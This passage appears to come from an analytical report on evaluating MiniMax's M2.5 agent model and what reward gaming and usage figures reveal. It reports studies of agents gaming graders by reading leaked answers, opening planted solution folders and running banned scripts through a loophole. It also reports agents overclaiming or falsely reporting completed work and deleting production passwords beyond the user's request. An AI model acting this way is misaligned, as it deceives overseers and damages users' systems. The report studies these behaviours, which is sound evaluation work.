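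The rule that search answers must rest on retrieved evidence leaves gaps too. An agent working on the 1976 FA Cup question could guess the club, find a match report and read off the 83rd minute without identifying the referee. The check would catch this only if it required evidence for each step, not just for the final answer. The evidence may also be a leaked answer. According to NIST, the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and blocking the site Hugging Face lowered their performance by about 15%.

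In office work, MiniMax's filter for made-up data could miss a plausible but invented market-share figure unless it compares every number with the source documents. As MiniMax describes it, the filter also doesn't cover false claims about the work itself, such as having checked every formula. In spreadsheet tasks, the grader compares cell values, so a typed number passes as easily as a working formula, even though it will be wrong once the inputs change.

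An agent that grades a finished application by using it can miss hidden faults. If the tennis court site removes a booked slot from the page without saving the booking, the agent will notice only if it reloads the page or logs in as another user. A grader that is a language model can also be misled. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes how a model trained to simulate tool results learned to add assurances of success. Its judge gave it higher scores, although its predictions were no more accurate. MiniMax requires its grader to give evidence for each verdict, which should make empty assurances less effective.

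Apart from the pass-to-pass tests, these guards mainly filter examples for supervised fine-tuning. Filtering keeps the model from imitating an attempt that took a shortcut, but the model can still find that shortcut during reinforcement learning unless the reward includes the same check.

Neither the release post nor the technical report gives a rate of reward gaming for M2.5. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, MiniMax uses the term "reward hacking" only when discussing role-play, where it monitors how varied the model's output is.

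### Outside tests of M2.5's conduct

The best direct evidence of reward gaming is the git-history shortcut that OpenHands found on Commit0. If the test had 16 libraries, removing the history reduced M2.5's successes from eight to three and those of its predecessor, M2.1, from four to two. M2.5 was therefore no less prone to this shortcut than M2.1, but the numbers are too small to show that M2.5's training made the problem worse.

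Other models do this too. The coding-tool company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Multilingual fell from 91.2% to 82.0% in a stricter harness. It says its own model's standard score on another benchmark "mixed coding ability with access to known fixes". MiniMax hasn't published a comparable strict run for M2.5, so the model's scores for repairing software may be somewhat inflated as well.

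CiberIA (2026) tested a free version of M2.5 for security and gave it a "MEDIUM" profile. CiberIA keeps the full set of tests and the scoring rules secret, so the label is not very informative. There appear to be no published rates for how often M2.5 falsely reports success, takes actions nobody requested, or refuses harmful requests. Studies have measured how common the first two problems are in similar agents, but not in M2.5.

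### What studies of similar agents found

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tests for reward gaming by planting the solution and the tests in a folder called "admin" in each of 89 terminal tasks and automatically recording whenever an agent opens them. With no warning, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 opened them in 44.9% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34.5%. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions lowered these rates to 25.0% and 15.9%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 47.7% to 59.8%. In one run with an explicit ban on reading the folder, GLM-5.2 executed the scripts in it, reasoning that running them wasn't the same as reading them.

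M2.5 may behave better or worse than GLM-5.2. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on text games and found that a model's rate for one kind of hack didn't predict its rate for another. Kimi K2.5, released around the same time as M2.5, read a hidden solution in 1.8% of trajectories but exploited a planted bug in 40%.

False reports of success are a separate problem, because an agent can do honest work and still exaggerate how much it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to decide whether a payment service was ready for release. All the files fitted in the models' context windows. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it.

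By this generous standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response was misleading because it claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. The closest comparisons for M2.5 are the four open-weight models, which all ran in Claude Code. GLM-5.3 left 60 of its 100 reviews incomplete and gave a misleading account of 39. DeepSeek V4 Flash left 67 incomplete and gave a misleading account of 57. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

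This problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. In one session, an agent said its change would ensure that certain database tables existed, but its code discarded every command that was supposed to create them.

The harness strongly affects how often an agent takes actions the user didn't request. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran about 7,500 trials on harmless requests in *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Deleting the passwords counts as overstepping. Agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of trials in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini's command-line tool, but in only 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, which asks before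 continuing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness. A single rate for M2.5 would therefore mean little without naming the harness, especially since MiniMax built the model to work in many of them.

Ordinary benchmarks miss most such behaviour. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that in up to 79% of runs on system tasks, agents left behind unrequested test scripts or drafts while still appearing to complete the task.

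### MiniMax's figures for its own use

MiniMax wrote in the release post that M2.5 autonomously completed 30% of the company's tasks, in departments from research to sales and finance, and generated 80% of newly committed code. MiniMax doesn't explain how it calculated either figure.

A company could count tasks from tickets in a project tracker, requests to an internal agent or a survey of employees. Each method would give a different result, and none would show how much work the tasks involved. If M2.5 completed 30 tasks that would each take an employee ten minutes, while employees did 70 that took an hour each, M2.5 would have done 30% of the tasks but less than 7% of the work measured in time. "Autonomously" is also vague, since an employee may have spent longer checking a result than it would have taken to produce it.

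The code figure could refer to lines, files or commits (saved sets of changes). If M2.5 writes 800 lines of tests and configuration and an engineer writes 200 lines of difficult pricing logic, M2.5 has produced 80% of the lines but, if each set is one commit, only half of the commits. The figure also doesn't measure how much of the committed code an engineer had to rewrite later.

The figures suggest that MiniMax found M2.5 useful enough for everyday work. They don't show that employees became more productive, or that M2.5 did the work better than M2.1 or a competitor's model would have. A company also has reasons to have its staff use its own product. And since MiniMax says it turned most of its internal tasks into training environments, M2.5 may have been doing work it was trained on. If so, its success there would be weak evidence of how well it performs at another company.

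### What users found

OpenHands tried M2.5 on several everyday tasks. It had the model address the comments on a pull request, assign open pull requests to suitable reviewers and find out why a web application wasn't displaying properly. M2.5 finished all of them, though some needed a little back-and-forth.

M2.5 also once pushed code to the wrong branch. A test-based reward can miss this kind of mistake, because the code may be correct even though it's in the wrong place. On an information-gathering benchmark, M2.5 occasionally left out the required tags around its answer, which lowered its score. This is the reverse of reward gaming, since the agent may have done the task but failed the check.

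mlabonne concluded that M2.5 wasn't consistent enough for production work, citing OpenHands' report. But he wrote of wrong branch "pushes", while OpenHands described only one. A handful of trials can show that such mistakes happen, not how often.

Coding agents commonly forget instructions. In MiniMax's benchmark of rule-following, every model obeyed more than 80% of the individual rules but obeyed all of them in only 10% to 30% of cases. This is roughly what one would expect if occasional lapses accumulate across the rules in each case.

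### What usage data can show

Usage data is an even more indirect guide. MiniMax reported that users had built over 10,000 "Experts", or reusable agent set-ups, on its platform, but not how many were in regular use. The coding tool Kilo ranks M2.5 96th in "Code Mode", on an undated page that doesn't explain the ranking. The low rank could reflect the arrival of newer models as easily as dissatisfaction with M2.5.

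Services such as OpenRouter, which pass users' requests on to many models, rank those models by the number of tokens they process. This favours models that use more tokens per task. On SWE-rebench, M2.5 used about three times as many tokens per problem as GPT-5.4, so it would look three times as popular if people gave both models the same number of tasks. Free access can also inflate use, and OpenHands offered M2.5 for free for a limited time after its release.

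Heavy use of M2.5 would show that many people found it good enough for its low price. It wouldn't show that reinforcement learning was the reason, because the price depends largely on the small number of active parameters and on what MiniMax chose to charge. Figures on how many users kept paying after a free trial, or how often developers accepted the model's changes without rewriting them, would be better evidence of quality.
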